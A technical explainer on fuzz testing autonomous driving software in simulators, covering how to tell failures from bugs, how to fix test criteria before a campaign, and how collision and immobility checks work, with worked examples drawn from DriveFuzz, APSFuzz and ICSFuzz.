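# Deciding whether an autonomous driving failure is a bug, and tracing it to its cause

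## Driving systems, fuzz testing, and the difference between a failure and a bug

An autonomous driving system is software that perceives the road, plans a path and controls a vehicle in place of a human driver. Much of its testing takes place in simulators, where crashes hurt nobody and a computer can run thousands of them. One method used there is fuzz testing, or fuzzing, in which a program called a fuzzer repeatedly runs the software on altered inputs, including some that its developers may not have expected. For a driving system, each input is a *scenario*, which specifies a map, a route, other road users, weather and a road surface. An automatic check called the *oracle* examines the data from each run and reports collisions, breaches of traffic rules and vehicles that have stopped moving.

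Such a report shows that something went wrong during the run, but the cause may be another driver, the simulator or a setting rather than a defect in the driving software. Determining the cause requires some knowledge of how the software works and how a fuzzer finds such events.

### The four stages and the closed loop

Most published work on tracing failures deals with modular driving systems, which divide the job among separate components. *A Survey on Automated Driving System Testing* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes four stages. Sensing collects raw data from cameras, radar, satellite positioning and lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light. Perception uses those data to determine where the vehicle is on its map, where the lanes run, what colour the traffic light is and which objects are nearby. Planning predicts how those objects will move, picks a route and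 a manoeuvre, and computes a short trajectory with speeds along it. Actuation, which many authors call control, converts the trajectory into steering, throttle and brake commands.

The stages form a closed loop. A brake command slows the vehicle, which changes where the next camera image is taken, and every later stage works from that image. If actuation steers slightly wide in a bend, perception then receives a view from the edge of the lane, and planning has to start from there. Shaw, Pennada and colleagues (2026) note in *A Systematic Mapping Study on the Debugging of Autonomous Driving Systems* that a single scenario often invokes each module hundreds or thousands of times, so an early error can change the other modules' inputs many times before a crash.

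An end-to-end system replaces perception, planning and control with one trained model that maps sensor data directly to commands. Its commands still affect what the sensors record next, but engineers have no intermediate list of detected objects or planned path to inspect. Shaw and colleagues exclude these systems from their study largely for that reason. They argue that debugging them is mostly general neural-network analysis, and that many existing debugging techniques assume access to internal modules.

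### One fuzzing cycle

DriveFuzz, which Kim, Jeon and colleagues presented in *Driving Quality-Guided Fuzzing* (2022), is a convenient example of the whole procedure. They ran it on Autoware, a full open-source driving system, and Behavior Agent, a simpler one that comes with the CARLA driving simulator. Researchers were still using DriveFuzz as a test engine in 2025. The *tested vehicle* is the simulated car that the driving system steers. A *campaign* is a planned series of fuzzing runs with fixed settings and a fixed budget.

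The campaign starts from deliberately simple seeds. Each of the 40 seeds has a map, a start and a destination, with sunny weather and no other traffic. Kim and colleagues first ran the driving system on every seed and kept only those it completed without trouble.

DriveFuzz then adds a vehicle, a pedestrian or a slippery puddle to the scenario. It produces a set of variants by changing, for instance, the added road user's starting point and speed, the puddle's friction or the weather. Some of the added road users obey every traffic rule, while others travel in a straight line to their destination, ignoring anything in the way. CARLA simulates each variant while the driving system drives, and the oracles check every frame. If they find a forbidden event, DriveFuzz stops the run and saves the record for later inspection.

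A run without such an event still yields information, because one uneventful drive can be much closer to a crash than another. DriveFuzz therefore computes a driving-quality score:

score = −(hard accelerations + hard brakings + hard turns + oversteers + understeers + c/d)

The first five terms are counts of simulation frames. A frame counts as hard braking, for example, when deceleration reaches 0.6 times the acceleration of gravity. A car oversteers when it turns more than the steering demands and understeers when it turns less. The variable d is the smallest distance to any other road user during the run, and c is a weight that the tester chooses. With c = 10, an invented run with 12 frames of hard braking and a closest approach of 2 metres scores −(12 + 5) = −17. A second invented run with only 4 such frames, in which the car passes a pedestrian at half a metre, scores −(4 + 20) = −24.

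DriveFuzz keeps the variant with the lowest score, here the second, and builds the next cycle on it by adding another road user or puddle. Traffic gets denser and the driving rougher until an oracle reports something or the fuzzer reaches the cycle limit. The fuzzer then moves to a new seed.

Ordinary fuzzers usually base their search on code coverage, the share of the program's code that the inputs have exercised. Kim and colleagues found this a poor guide for driving. During six hours of fuzzing Autoware, coverage levelled off early at about 32%, while the vehicle kept behaving in new ways. The driving score helped. In six-hour runs from the same seed, DriveFuzz recorded an average of 19 misbehaviours with the score and 10 without it, but all 19 or so traced back to the same three entries in the paper's bug table.

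### Failure, bug and root cause

*Misbehaviour* is an event that the campaign's criteria forbid, such as a collision or running a red light. The *oracle* is the rule or program that determines from a run's data whether misbehaviour occurred. A run with misbehaviour is a *failure*, whatever the reason. A *bug* is a defect in the driving system's code, model, configuration or design whose correction removes the failure. Published definitions of a bug differ, and some are much looser. The *root cause* is the condition furthest back in the causal chain whose correction would have prevented the failure. It can be a bug, but it can also lie outside the driving system.

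Chur, Santos de Moura and colleagues (2026), in *Before Autonomy Takes Control*, make a similar distinction for robots in general, between the failure a test reveals and the underlying erroneous or missing code. They add that robot failures often arise from interactions among components or from an unpredictable environment, so finding the source requires a separate analysis.

In an invented example, the tested vehicle approaches a junction at 10 metres per second (36 km/h), a van crosses from the right, and the two collide. The oracle records the time, the place and the other vehicle involved, but at least four different sequences of events are consistent with that record.

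| Explanation | What happened | What would have prevented the collision | Bug in the driving system? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planner defect | Perception located the van correctly, but the planner checks only for objects in its own lane | Correcting the planner's check | Yes |
| Reckless driver | The van ran a red light when the tested vehicle was 4 metres away | A van that stops at red | No |
| Simulator error | The driving system commanded full braking in good time, but the simulator did not apply the command | Correcting the simulator | No |
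| Wrong setting | A configuration file overstates how hard the car can brake, so braking starts too late | Correcting the value | Yes, if the value belongs to the driving system; no, if the tester entered it wrongly during set-up |

The wrong setting can cause a crash even when every line of code does what its programmer intended. Stopping distance is the square of the speed divided by twice the deceleration. If the file lists the car's maximum deceleration as 9 metres per second squared, the planner computes a stopping distance of 5.6 metres. If the simulated car can brake at only 6, it needs 8.3 metres and hits the van at about 21 km/h.

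In the case of the reckless driver, the same figures show that no braking from 4 metres away could have stopped the car. The tested vehicle therefore bears no *responsibility*, meaning that it was not the one that should have prevented the collision. The report is still not a *false alarm*, which is a report of misbehaviour when nothing breached the criteria. The oracle correctly reported a collision, even though there is no bug.

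Three of these histories match bugs in the DriveFuzz table. Behavior Agent's planner checked for obstacles only in the vehicle's own lane, so it missed them at junctions. CARLA sometimes failed to apply Autoware's control commands properly. Autoware's default configuration contained a distance value so large that the car cut across the kerb in sharp right turns. Kim and colleagues identified each cause only by replaying the recordings and working through the components.

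### Why people take a failure for a bug

The published pseudocode of DriveFuzz saves every run with misbehaviour through a function named "save_bug_report", before anyone has looked for a cause. Calling such failures bugs is common in this field, and the practice comes from ordinary fuzzing, where it does much less harm.

*The Art, Science, and Engineering of Fuzzing* (Manès, Han and colleagues, 2018) uses the term "bug oracle" for the mechanism that decides whether a run has revealed a bug. The standard oracle flags any run that the operating system ends with a fatal signal, typically after the program has accessed memory it is not allowed to use. Some memory errors do not crash the program, so developers add detectors called sanitizers. LLVM's *AddressSanitizer*, which a compiler builds into the program under test, stops the run at the first illegal access it detects. It reports the source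 file and line of the access, along with the calls that allocated and freed the memory. According to the manual, false positives are not expected, except from one check on containers, and a developer who seems to have found one should look again.

This confidence is possible because the rule holds for every program and every input. Whether it is a video player or a web browser, a program must not read memory it has already released, and no input, however malformed, makes such a read correct. The violation is therefore itself evidence of a defect. In the mathematics of *Robustness-Aware Evaluation and Enhancement of Mutation-Based Fuzzing for Bug Discovery* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026), an input that produces abnormal behaviour of a listed kind counts as triggering a bug, with no further condition.

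In driving, a failure does not always indicate a bug. The oracle uses physical outcomes such as positions, speeds and contacts, and an extreme enough scenario can make even a flawless driving system collide. Li, Sifakis and colleagues (2025) warn in *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* that many test methods create situations the vehicle cannot handle within its braking and acceleration limits, then mark it as having failed. They call this false rejection.

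*Multi-modal Traffic Scenario Generation for Autonomous Driving System Testing* (2025) provides data for estimating how much the distinction between failures and bugs matters. The paper presents a tool for generating seed scenarios and tests it by fuzzing six driving systems, five of them with DriveFuzz, in ten six-hour runs each. The "total # of bugs" in its results table, which ranges from 391 to 552 per system, is actually a count of failures. The authors reviewed all the failures by hand and attributed between 80.1% and 88.0% of them to the driving system for each system tested, which leaves roughly 450 of the 2,731 "bugs" with some other cause. For Autoware, 9.1% of the failures came from abnormal behaviour by other road users, such as a car driving into the tested vehicle from behind, and 4.4% came from bad starting positions, such as pedestrians appearing on a highway.

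The remaining 80-odd per cent is not a count of bugs either, because attributing a crash to the driving system does not identify a defect in it, and one defect can cause many crashes.

Other software also makes it hard to tell whether a failure is a bug and to trace it to its cause, though driving is a severe case. The contrast is sharpest for memory errors, but even there the crash can occur far from the code that corrupted the memory, as Manès and colleagues point out. Sanitizers also cannot detect logic bugs. *SoK* (2026), a survey of attacks on web browsers, says many fuzzers try to find these by running the same input in different ways and comparing the results. However, *SmartOracle* (2026), a study of such comparisons, reports that most of the discrepancies in a typical run turn out not to be bugs that anyone can act on.

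### The oracle problem

Nobody has a complete specification of correct driving to compare a run against, and better-engineered checks can narrow that gap but not close it. Software testers call the general difficulty the oracle problem. In *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, Barr, Harman and colleagues define it as the challenge of telling, for a given input, the desired behaviour from potentially incorrect behaviour. They imagine a "ground truth" oracle that always gives the right answer, and say it is unknowable in all but the most trivial cases. A real oracle is *sound* if everything it accepts is correct, and *complete* if it accepts everything that is correct.

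A check for collisions alone is unsound, because it accepts a car that runs a red light without hitting anything, and incomplete, because it rejects a car that drove perfectly but could not avoid a collision. Adding a rule against crossing a yellow line catches more bad driving, but Kim and colleagues themselves note that crossing the line, an infraction on a two-lane expressway, is harmless when the driver does it to avoid a vehicle blocking the road. Each exception needs a further rule. *Constrained Co-evolutionary Metamorphic Differential Testing for Autonomous Systems with an Interpretability Approach* (2025) states that encoding every nuance of safe behaviour in fixed rules is generally infeasible, and that human experts sometimes disagree about the correct manoeuvre in a new situation.

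A pass can be as hard to interpret as a failure. Li and colleagues describe a car that approaches a green light at a distance and speed that let it through without any change. The oracle reports no violation, but the run doesn't show whether the driving was appropriate or reckless.

Other fields have found partial ways around the problem. Donaldson (2026), in *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back*, describes testing compilers for graphics programs, where the language deliberately leaves numerical precision open, so there is no single correct image to check against. His team rewrote each program in ways that should not alter the picture and compared the images from the two versions. A large difference pointed to a compiler bug. Researchers have applied this method, called metamorphic testing, to driving by changing the surroundings in a scenario and looking for inconsistent behaviour. The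 method transfers imperfectly because a careful driver does slow down in rain, so someone still has to decide how much change in behaviour is acceptable.

Kim and colleagues made their oracles configurable and attached the full sensor record to each report, so that users can adjust the rules for the system they are testing. Whoever runs the fuzzing campaign therefore decides what to forbid.

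## Deciding before the campaign what counts as misbehaviour

Suppose the tested vehicle stopped for no obvious reason in five runs, staying still for 45, 55, 70, 130 and 310 seconds. If the limit on standing still is 50 seconds, four of these runs count as failures. With a limit of 60 seconds, three do, and with a limit of five minutes, only one does. Researchers have used all three limits. A tester who picks one after looking at the results can inflate the number of failures or hide most of them, perhaps without meaning to.

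If testers change the definition of misbehaviour after the campaign, the recordings may be too short to apply the new one. DriveFuzz stops a run at the first report, and Kim and colleagues set a 60-second limit on standing still, so the record of a stationary car ends after about a minute. A tester who later decides that five minutes would have been fairer cannot tell whether the car would have moved off at 61 seconds. Similarly, if a strict rule on lane markings ends the run when the car crosses a line, the tester cannot tell whether the car would have hit something two seconds later.

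Without written rules, two people can also sort the same run differently. Kim and colleagues deliberately allowed scenarios with a person on a highway, because the person might be the driver of a broken-down car. The 2025 study of traffic scenarios, which sorted 2,731 failures by hand, treated pedestrians on a highway as a bad starting position and therefore a reason not to attribute the failure to the driving system. Both choices are defensible, but counts that rest on different choices can't be compared.

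Li and colleagues argue that testers should state their criteria openly and define them objectively enough to leave no room for arbitrary interpretation. Industry has not reached that point. *From Research to Practice* (Song, Nouri and colleagues, 2026), a study with 21 practitioners at a large car maker, lists the lack of established acceptance criteria among the reasons testing remains difficult. Four of the practitioners proposed twelve research questions, on topics such as coverage and the credibility of simulators. None directly concerns what should count as a failed run. An earlier survey, *Simulation-Based Fuzzing for Autonomous Driving Systems* (Dai, Li and colleagues, 2023), judged the technique to be at an early stage and far from dealing faithfully with safety problems.

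### How published definitions differ

Kim and colleagues limit their oracles to "obvious illegal acts", judged by definite standards. *Dance of the ADS* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) defines a bug as any deviation from the system's "expected performance or safety standards". Such a deviation can include reduced functionality or a potential hazard. The paper reports 58 bugs in six driving systems.

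Both papers nevertheless check for almost the same events, including collisions, speeding, running red lights, crossing lane markings and standing still too long. The broad definition matters later, when someone reads the logs and decides what to list as a bug, because it does not specify whose expectations count. Wang and colleagues list Autoware's failure to detect traffic lights in the CARLA simulator as a bug, but suggest that the detection model may not be tuned for simulated objects. A developer who never claimed to support CARLA's traffic lights could reasonably object to calling this a bug.

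Parking needs a different list. Bu, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *APSFuzz*, fuzzed Autoware's parking function, where there are no lane lines for the car to cross and where a car can avoid every obstacle and still end up crooked in its bay. Drawing on international standards for parking systems, they forbade four events:

- a collision
- 50 seconds without a driving decision
- failure to finish parking within 120 seconds
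- a final angle of more than 15 degrees to the side of the bay.

They found 74 distinct failing scenarios and traced them to five root causes. Only 8 were collisions. The other 66 were 32 cases of a stuck car, 19 timeouts and 15 bad final angles, and a campaign that checked only for collisions would have missed them all. The five-minute limit that Wang and colleagues typically use for a stuck vehicle could never take effect in a task that has to end within two minutes.

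*智能网联汽车自动驾驶系统道路通行规定符合性模拟仿真测试要求及方法* (2025), published by the China Road Traffic Safety Association (中国道路交通安全协会), is a standard for testing in simulation whether driving systems obey traffic rules. It settles several decisions before any test begins. Its drafters came from a police research centre and from companies including Baidu, which develops its own driving system. They wrote rules for passing or failing a vehicle and did not define a bug.

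| Source | What it forbids | Limit on standing still | Other road users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | Collisions, speeding, crossing lane markings, running red lights, immobility | 60 seconds, excluding legitimate stops | Vehicles up to 20 mph, pedestrians up to 6 mph |
| Wang and colleagues | The same events | Typically five minutes | Vehicles at 7 to 22 mph, pedestrians at 2 to 9 mph, unless CARLA's autopilot controls them |
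| Bu and colleagues | Collisions, getting stuck, finishing late, parking at a bad angle | 50 seconds without a driving decision | Vehicles and pedestrians timed to meet the tested vehicle |
| China Road Traffic Safety Association | Breaches of traffic rules, accidents for which the vehicle bears equal or greater responsibility, unreasonable risk to others | No general figure | Scenarios modelled on actual traffic |

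If another car rams the stationary tested vehicle from behind, the collision counts as a failure under the first three sets of rules. It usually doesn't under the Chinese standard, because the tested vehicle would not bear half the responsibility.

### Operating conditions

Testers need to know which roads, weather and tasks the developers claim their system can handle. The association requires this list to be settled before testing and provides a checklist for it. The checklist includes snow-covered roads, tunnels, roundabouts, level crossings, hail, darkness, livestock, police hand signals and the vehicle's speed range. Testers then choose test items that match the list.

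Two entries in the DriveFuzz bug table show why this matters. In one, Autoware mistook the road ahead for an obstacle at the bottom of a descent steeper than 30 degrees (a gradient of about 58%), which is far steeper than ordinary public roads. In the other, it planned an impossible path because the tester had given it an unreachable destination. Autoware's developers confirmed both as bugs, but a campaign limited to normal city driving could have excluded both scenarios.

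A vehicle can still misbehave after it leaves its declared conditions. Under the Chinese standard, a driving system that detects it is outside these conditions must prompt the driver to take over or bring the vehicle to a state of minimal risk. Testers can adopt a similar rule for a campaign and forbid the vehicle from driving on as normal in a snowstorm that its developers never claimed it could handle.

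The tester also has to decide which components to test. When connected to CARLA, Autoware recognised pedestrians poorly and took a long time to locate itself, so Bu and colleagues gave it the true positions. They acknowledge that this hides defects in perception and localisation. Wang and colleagues included perception in their tests and counted its mistakes. Supplying true positions suits a study of parking manoeuvres, and including perception suits a study of the whole system, provided that the tester makes the choice in advance and reports it.

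### Forbidden events, thresholds and exceptions

The list of forbidden events should be complete before the first run. The DriveFuzz bug table includes a failure that the oracles described in the paper do not cover. Behavior Agent always stopped more than 10 metres short of its destination and so failed to complete the route. Forbidding this is sensible, but a reader cannot tell whether Kim and colleagues applied the same rule to every run.

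The list can also draw on sources other than traffic law. *A Rule-Driven Approach for Safety-Violation Search in Autonomous Driving Systems* (Sun, Hou and Liu, 2024) takes safety rules from vehicle manuals and fuzzes against them. The Chinese standard also forbids unreasonable hard braking, swerving and acceleration. In DriveFuzz, hard braking only lowers the driving score, so a run with a lot of hard braking can still pass.

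"Unreasonable" leaves each tester to choose a limit, and the standard gives no figure. A usable entry states a number, a unit and how long the condition must last. It should also give a reason for the number, because a precise threshold can still be a poor one. Take the 15-degree limit for parking and a car 4.5 metres long and 1.8 metres wide. If the car stops at 14 degrees, it passes, but it takes up a width of

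1.8 × cos 14° + 4.5 × sin 14° ≈ 2.8 metres,

which is more than a 2.5-metre bay provides. Li and colleagues use the term false acceptance for a pass that a loose threshold makes possible.

Exceptions need to be as precise as the rules. If the rule against crossing a line ends with "except when necessary", a tester can excuse almost any crossing afterwards. A workable exception might require that a stationary object blocks the lane and that no oncoming vehicle is within 150 metres. A crossing that meets these conditions is still a failure unless the written criteria include the exception, in which case reporting it is a false alarm.

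### Which behaviour of other road users to admit

DriveFuzz limits distance and speed to exclude some scenarios that no driving system could handle. Road users start at least a few metres apart and cannot overlap with buildings or traffic lights. All road users are in place before driving begins, so none can appear suddenly. DriveFuzz also caps their speeds, and Kim and colleagues give 20 mph (32 km/h) for vehicles and 6 mph (10 km/h) for pedestrians as examples of conservative limits.

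When a random position breaks the distance rule, DriveFuzz picks another. It needed 300 retries on average and about 2,000 in an extreme case. The retries take little time compared with the simulation.

The limits and the simple movements available to road users prevent a pedestrian from standing still until the car is close and then jumping in front of it. Some unavoidable collisions are still possible. A pedestrian walking steadily at 6 mph can emerge from behind a parked van and cover the last metre to the car's path in about 0.4 seconds. A car at 10 metres per second travels 4 metres in that time and needs more than 8 metres to stop, even with full braking at 6 metres per second squared.

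The speed limits can also hide bugs. DriveFuzz includes highway seeds, but with these settings no other vehicle on the highway exceeds 20 mph, so the tested vehicle never has to merge into fast traffic or deal with a car approaching quickly from behind. A planner that takes 3 seconds to respond to crossing traffic would still have time to respond to a car that appears 40 metres from the crossing point at 20 mph, because the car takes 4.5 seconds to get there. At 40 mph the car would take 2.2 seconds, and the defect would become visible. The ranges in *Dance of the ADS* have a similar weakness, since their upper limit for vehicles is about 22 mph.

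Wang and colleagues also criticise DriveFuzz for placing road users at random near the tested vehicle's starting position without using the road layout. This can produce unreasonable positions and unreachable destinations. Their own method takes starting points and paths from the road map, which makes the placements more plausible, but a vehicle on a valid path can still drive recklessly.

Li and colleagues are stricter, because their normal operating conditions require every other road user to obey traffic law. Applied to DriveFuzz, that rule would exclude the reckless vehicles in four of the bug table's entries, where Autoware and Behavior Agent took no action to avoid a vehicle approaching from the side or from behind. It would also exclude drivers who run red lights, even though a real car will eventually encounter them.

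They also require that even the hardest test leave the vehicle at least one manoeuvre it can physically carry out. This is a better basis for admitting rule-breakers than a fixed speed limit, because it concerns whether the collision was avoidable. To apply it, the tester has to make assumptions about reaction time, braking and visibility, and write them down. Whether the vehicle should have prevented an avoidable collision is a separate question of responsibility.

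Runs that fail the admissibility rule are still worth keeping because they can reveal real defects. Bu and colleagues describe a vehicle that crept towards Autoware's planned parking path at 0.02 metres per second, or 2.4 metres in two minutes. Few drivers do that, and a minimum speed of 3 metres per second, as in *Dance of the ADS*, would exclude the run. Autoware kept treating the vehicle as a new obstacle and replanned until time ran out. The cause was a defect in how its planner weighed possible paths, which the developers corrected.

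### Missing features and settings

The DriveFuzz table lists 30 new bugs in the two driving systems. Kim and colleagues classify 22 as logic errors, six as missing features and two as faulty settings. A tester who excludes missing features would report 24 bugs from the same evidence, and one who also excludes faulty settings would report 22.

A tester can decide whether a missing feature is a defect by checking what the developers claim in the documentation. If they claim that the system avoids vehicles approaching from the side, the absence of that function is a defect. If they don't, the tester can list the absence separately as a limitation, though it may still make the system unfit for public roads.

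Some features may not belong to the driving system. One of the six missing features is electronic stability control, which brakes individual wheels when a car skids. Kim and colleagues count its absence against Behavior Agent, but in production cars a separate brake controller normally provides it, so another tester could attribute the same skid to the simulated vehicle.

One missing capability can also cause many of the failures in a campaign. In six-hour tests on a straight road, Wang and colleagues' fuzzer found 33 failing Autoware scenarios, 19 of which involved running a red light. AV-Fuzzer, an older tool, found 60, of which 28 were red-light violations. These violations happened mainly because Autoware did not recognise traffic lights in CARLA. A tester who knows this beforehand can record it once as a known limitation and turn off the red-light check, which would leave 14 failures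 to investigate from Wang and colleagues' fuzzer and 32 from AV-Fuzzer.

The decision sheet should record who chose the value of each setting. The default that made Autoware cut across kerbs came with the software, so it counts as part of the driving system. A vehicle mass that the tester entered incorrectly belongs to the set-up. Some values fall between the two, such as steering parameters that each user must tune for a particular car. The tester can treat these as part of the driving system only if the system's developers provide values for the simulated vehicle.

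### Evidence and undecided cases

The strongest evidence for a bug is a repair followed by a run without the failure. Published work often relies on weaker evidence. When Kim and colleagues published their table, developers had acknowledged 10 of the 33 new bugs, including two in the simulator. Of the five root causes in *APSFuzz*, developers had corrected one, confirmed two and not yet confirmed the other two. The sheet should state which level of evidence is required to call something a bug, and what to call a likely defect that doesn't meet it.

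Repeating the run is an easy first check. Under the Chinese standard, testers run each case at least three times and change neither the driving system nor the test tools during the campaign. If something other than the driving system caused a failure, they remove that cause and repeat the test.

The sheet must also state how many repeats have to fail. Suppose a defect causes a collision in half of all runs of the same scenario. The chance that three repeats all end in a collision is 0.5³, or 12.5%. A rule that requires all three repeats to fail would therefore discard this defect seven times out of eight.

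Analysing one accident by hand takes 4.4 hours on average, according to 沈 (Shen, 2023) in *优化无人驾驶系统仿真模糊测试*, a commentary on the survey by Dai and colleagues. At that rate, the 74 failing scenarios in *APSFuzz* would take about 326 hours. A team that does not have that much time should decide before the campaign which failures to examine in full, for example by drawing a random sample from each type of event. Otherwise it may choose the ones that look easiest to explain.

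Some cases will remain unclear and need their own class. With only two classes, a reviewer has to guess, and a team under pressure may guess in its own favour. If reviewers trace 25 of 40 failures to the driving system and 9 to other causes, and leave 6 undecided, the driving system accounts for between 25 and 31 failures, or 63% to 78%. Reviewers should record what evidence is missing for each undecided case, so that someone can return to it.

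### A completed decision sheet

The following invented sheet is for a campaign on city driving.

| Decision | Entry written before the first run |
|---|---|
| Versions | Record the versions and settings of the driving system and simulator; change nothing during the campaign |
| Operating conditions | Marked city streets, up to 50 km/h, daylight, dry or rainy; no snow or roadworks |
| Forbidden events | Any collision; entering a junction on red; crossing a solid line; standing still |
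| Thresholds | Standing still means 60 seconds below 0.1 m/s; the simulation continues until the vehicle moves or 300 seconds have passed |
| Exceptions | Stops at red lights and in queues; crossing a solid line when a stationary object blocks the lane and no oncoming vehicle is within 150 metres |
| Other road users | Vehicles up to 50 km/h, pedestrians up to 4 m/s; when a rule-breaker becomes visible, the tested vehicle must still have room to stop, with 1 second to react and braking at 6 m/s²; store all other runs separately |
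| Missing features | A bug if the developers' documentation claims the function; otherwise a limitation |
| Settings | Values supplied with the driving system belong to it; values entered by the tester belong to the set-up |
| Evidence for a bug | The misbehaviour recurs in at least two of three repeats, the data identify a cause, and correcting it removes the failure |
| Undecided | Any failure that lacks this evidence and has no other established cause, or on which two reviewers disagree; state what is missing |

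Three invented runs from the campaign show how a tester would apply it.

| Run | What happened | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A parked lorry blocks the lane. The tested vehicle crosses a solid line to pass it, with the nearest oncoming vehicle 200 metres away. The oracle reports a crossing. | False alarm: the run meets both conditions of the exception |
| 2 | A child 1.1 metres tall steps into the road 25 metres ahead of the tested vehicle, which is travelling at 10 m/s and does not brake. It hits the child in all three repeats. A supplied setting makes perception ignore objects lower than 1.2 metres. Reducing the value to 0.3 metres removes the collision. | Bug: the vehicle needed 18.3 metres to react and stop, so the scenario was admissible, and the setting belongs to the driving system |
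| 3 | The tested vehicle stands at an empty junction for 90 seconds and then drives on. This happens again in one of three repeats. The recording does not include the planner's internal messages. | Failure, undecided: too few repeats failed, and the data needed to find the cause are missing |

Under the five-minute limit of Wang and colleagues, run 3 would have passed.

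## Checking for collisions and for a vehicle that has stopped moving

The invented decision sheet forbids any collision and any unexplained halt of 60 seconds. Checking thousands of runs for these events requires a program that recognises them in the simulator's data. Such a program can be short. DriveFuzz's oracles, including its traffic-rule checks, are only 119 lines of Python. Most of the work is deciding what counts as contact and which halts to excuse.

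### The simulator's contact sensor

A driving simulator's physics engine computes how solid objects push against one another. The usual collision check is a contact sensor, which is software that passes on the engine's reports of contact. According to CARLA's *Sensors reference*, its sensor registers an event each time the vehicle carrying it hits something, and can register several in one simulation step. Each event contains the frame number, the time, the other object and the impulse, which measures how hard the two pushed against each other. CARLA also creates stand-in objects for buildings and bushes so that they can be identified in the record.

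The sensor has no settings, so testers have to filter its events themselves. Kim and colleagues counted contact with any object, so they detected Autoware hitting fences and street lights after it cut across a kerb. *Teach-to-Crash* (2026), which uses language models to write scenarios that end in a crash, counts only contact with the road users placed in the scenario, and can also ignore contact at the rear of the tested vehicle. Counting only road users suits a study of conflicts in traffic, but it would miss the collisions with fences and street lights.

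Filtering by impulse, which is mass times change in speed, is riskier. Suppose a tester wants to ignore scrapes that slow a 1,500-kilogram car by less than 0.1 metres per second, so they discard every event below 150 newton-seconds. If the car hits a 70-kilogram pedestrian and pushes them from rest to 2 metres per second, the impulse is only 140 newton-seconds, so the filter discards that collision too.

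The sensor can report collisions that a viewer of the recording would not recognise. Naziri and Stocco (2025), in *Misbehavior Forecasting for Focused Autonomous Driving Systems Testing*, found that vehicles that started directly on the road collided with invisible objects on CARLA's maps. They avoided these collisions by starting the vehicles 2 metres above the road and letting gravity lower them.

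The collision sensor can also fail to report a collision. In 2018 CARLA's developers released a new car model with collisions switched off, so it registered none (*We are releasing a patch fixing some of the issues of 0.8.3*, 2018). In *Collision doesn't get Hit Event*, a post on the forum for Unreal, the game engine CARLA runs on, a user described a sensor that registered a pedestrian's contact with one half of a vehicle but not the other, and guessed that the engine was not generating the event. One unconfirmed post is weak evidence, but later systematic work found similar gaps.

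### Overlapping boxes

A second kind of check does not use the sensor at all. The simulator has the position, size and heading of every object, so a program can draw a three-dimensional box around each one and compute how far two boxes overlap. The standard measure is intersection over union, or IoU:

IoU = shared volume ÷ (volume of A + volume of B − shared volume)

The overlap score is 0 when the boxes do not overlap and 1 when they coincide. If two boxes face the same way, their shared volume is the product of their shared length, width and height.

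Take a car 4.5 metres long, 1.8 wide and 1.5 high, with a volume of 12.15 cubic metres. A cyclist's box measures 1.8 by 0.6 by 1.7 metres, or 1.84 cubic metres. The car's front corner enters the cyclist's box to a depth of 10 centimetres and a width of 30 centimetres, over the car's full height. The shared volume is 0.1 × 0.3 × 1.5 = 0.045 cubic metres, and

IoU = 0.045 ÷ (12.15 + 1.84 − 0.045) ≈ 0.003.

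If the car instead runs 10 centimetres into the back of an identical car across its full width, the IoU is about 0.011. A threshold of 0.01 would report this collision but miss the collision with the cyclist. Even if the cyclist's box were entirely within the car's outline, the IoU would reach only 0.13, because the car is so much larger. To use one threshold for all road users, a tester could divide the shared volume by the volume of the smaller box instead.

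A threshold of zero creates the opposite problem, because two boxes can overlap slightly without any contact between the objects inside them. The box around a cyclist contains a lot of empty space, and a car has rounded corners. The boxes must also turn with the vehicles. If a program keeps them parallel to the map's axes, the box around this car grows from 8.1 to 19.8 square metres when the car is at 45 degrees, and the program will report collisions with vehicles that are well clear of it.

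### Collisions that the sensor ignores

*ICSFuzz* (Fu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) uses overlapping boxes to look for faults in the contact sensor. The program records an "ignored collision" when the IoU reaches a threshold and the sensor reports nothing. The paper does not give the threshold, although the example above shows how much the result depends on it.

ICSFuzz starts from scenarios in which a collision is certain, such as a car driving at 20 metres per second behind another at 10. It then changes the distance, speed and angle in small steps. Fu and colleagues tested one simulator, CARLA 0.9.13. They ruled out LGSVL because its developers had stopped working on it.

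In 36 hours they found 473 ignored collisions, which they grouped into ten types. Most types involved a graze, but in three the car could knock down a cyclist or pedestrian, and in one it sent a bicycle flying. The sensor missed glancing contacts more often than direct ones. In the lane-change scenarios, for example, it missed fewer than 1% of collisions when the car drove straight ahead and up to about 16% at sharp angles.

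For comparison, they ran DriveFuzz with the same box check for 36 hours, and it found 12 ignored collisions of three types. The paper's headline figure of 10 to 20 times more for ICSFuzz compares the share of tested scenarios that contained an ignored collision. When one car followed another, for example, the share was 25.6% for ICSFuzz and 1.15% for DriveFuzz. The ratio of the collision counts is closer to 40.

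DriveFuzz starts from uneventful drives and has to provoke a collision before the sensor can fail to report it, so neither ratio means that DriveFuzz is worse at finding defects in driving software. ICSFuzz counts each combination of distance, speed and angle as a separate case, so the number of cases depends on the size of the steps, and the 473 cases are not 473 different defects in CARLA.

CARLA's developers confirmed all the cases and soon fixed some. One received an entry in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities, though Fu and colleagues withheld its number. It is probably NVD's *CVE-2024-33903*, which states that the collision sensor in CARLA versions up to 0.9.15.2 mishandles some situations with pedestrians or bicycles. Positive Technologies' *PT-2024-25538* (2024) credits the discovery to "Aoooooa", which is also the account name in the address of ICSFuzz's project site.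 OSV's *CVE-2024-33903* (2024) links to a code change that fixes the flaw, but *Teach-to-Crash*, from September 2026, still used version 0.9.12, one of the affected versions.

A campaign that relies on the sensor alone records a collision as a pass whenever the sensor fails to report it. Running the box check alongside the sensor adds little overhead, and a person can then watch the recordings where the two disagree. Even when they agree, the result may still depend on the simulator. *SimFusion* (2026) notes that the same scenario can fail in one simulator and pass in another.

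### A timer with exceptions

DriveFuzz's immobility check reports a vehicle that stays still past a 60-second limit, unless the stop is legitimate. Three of the 30 bugs that Kim and colleagues list in the two driving systems showed up only as a vehicle that would not move, so the collision check alone would have missed them.

A simple version of the timer does one of three things in every frame:

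- If the vehicle is moving, set the timer to zero.
- If the vehicle is stationary for a legitimate reason, leave the timer as it is.
- If the vehicle is stationary for any other reason, add the length of the frame.

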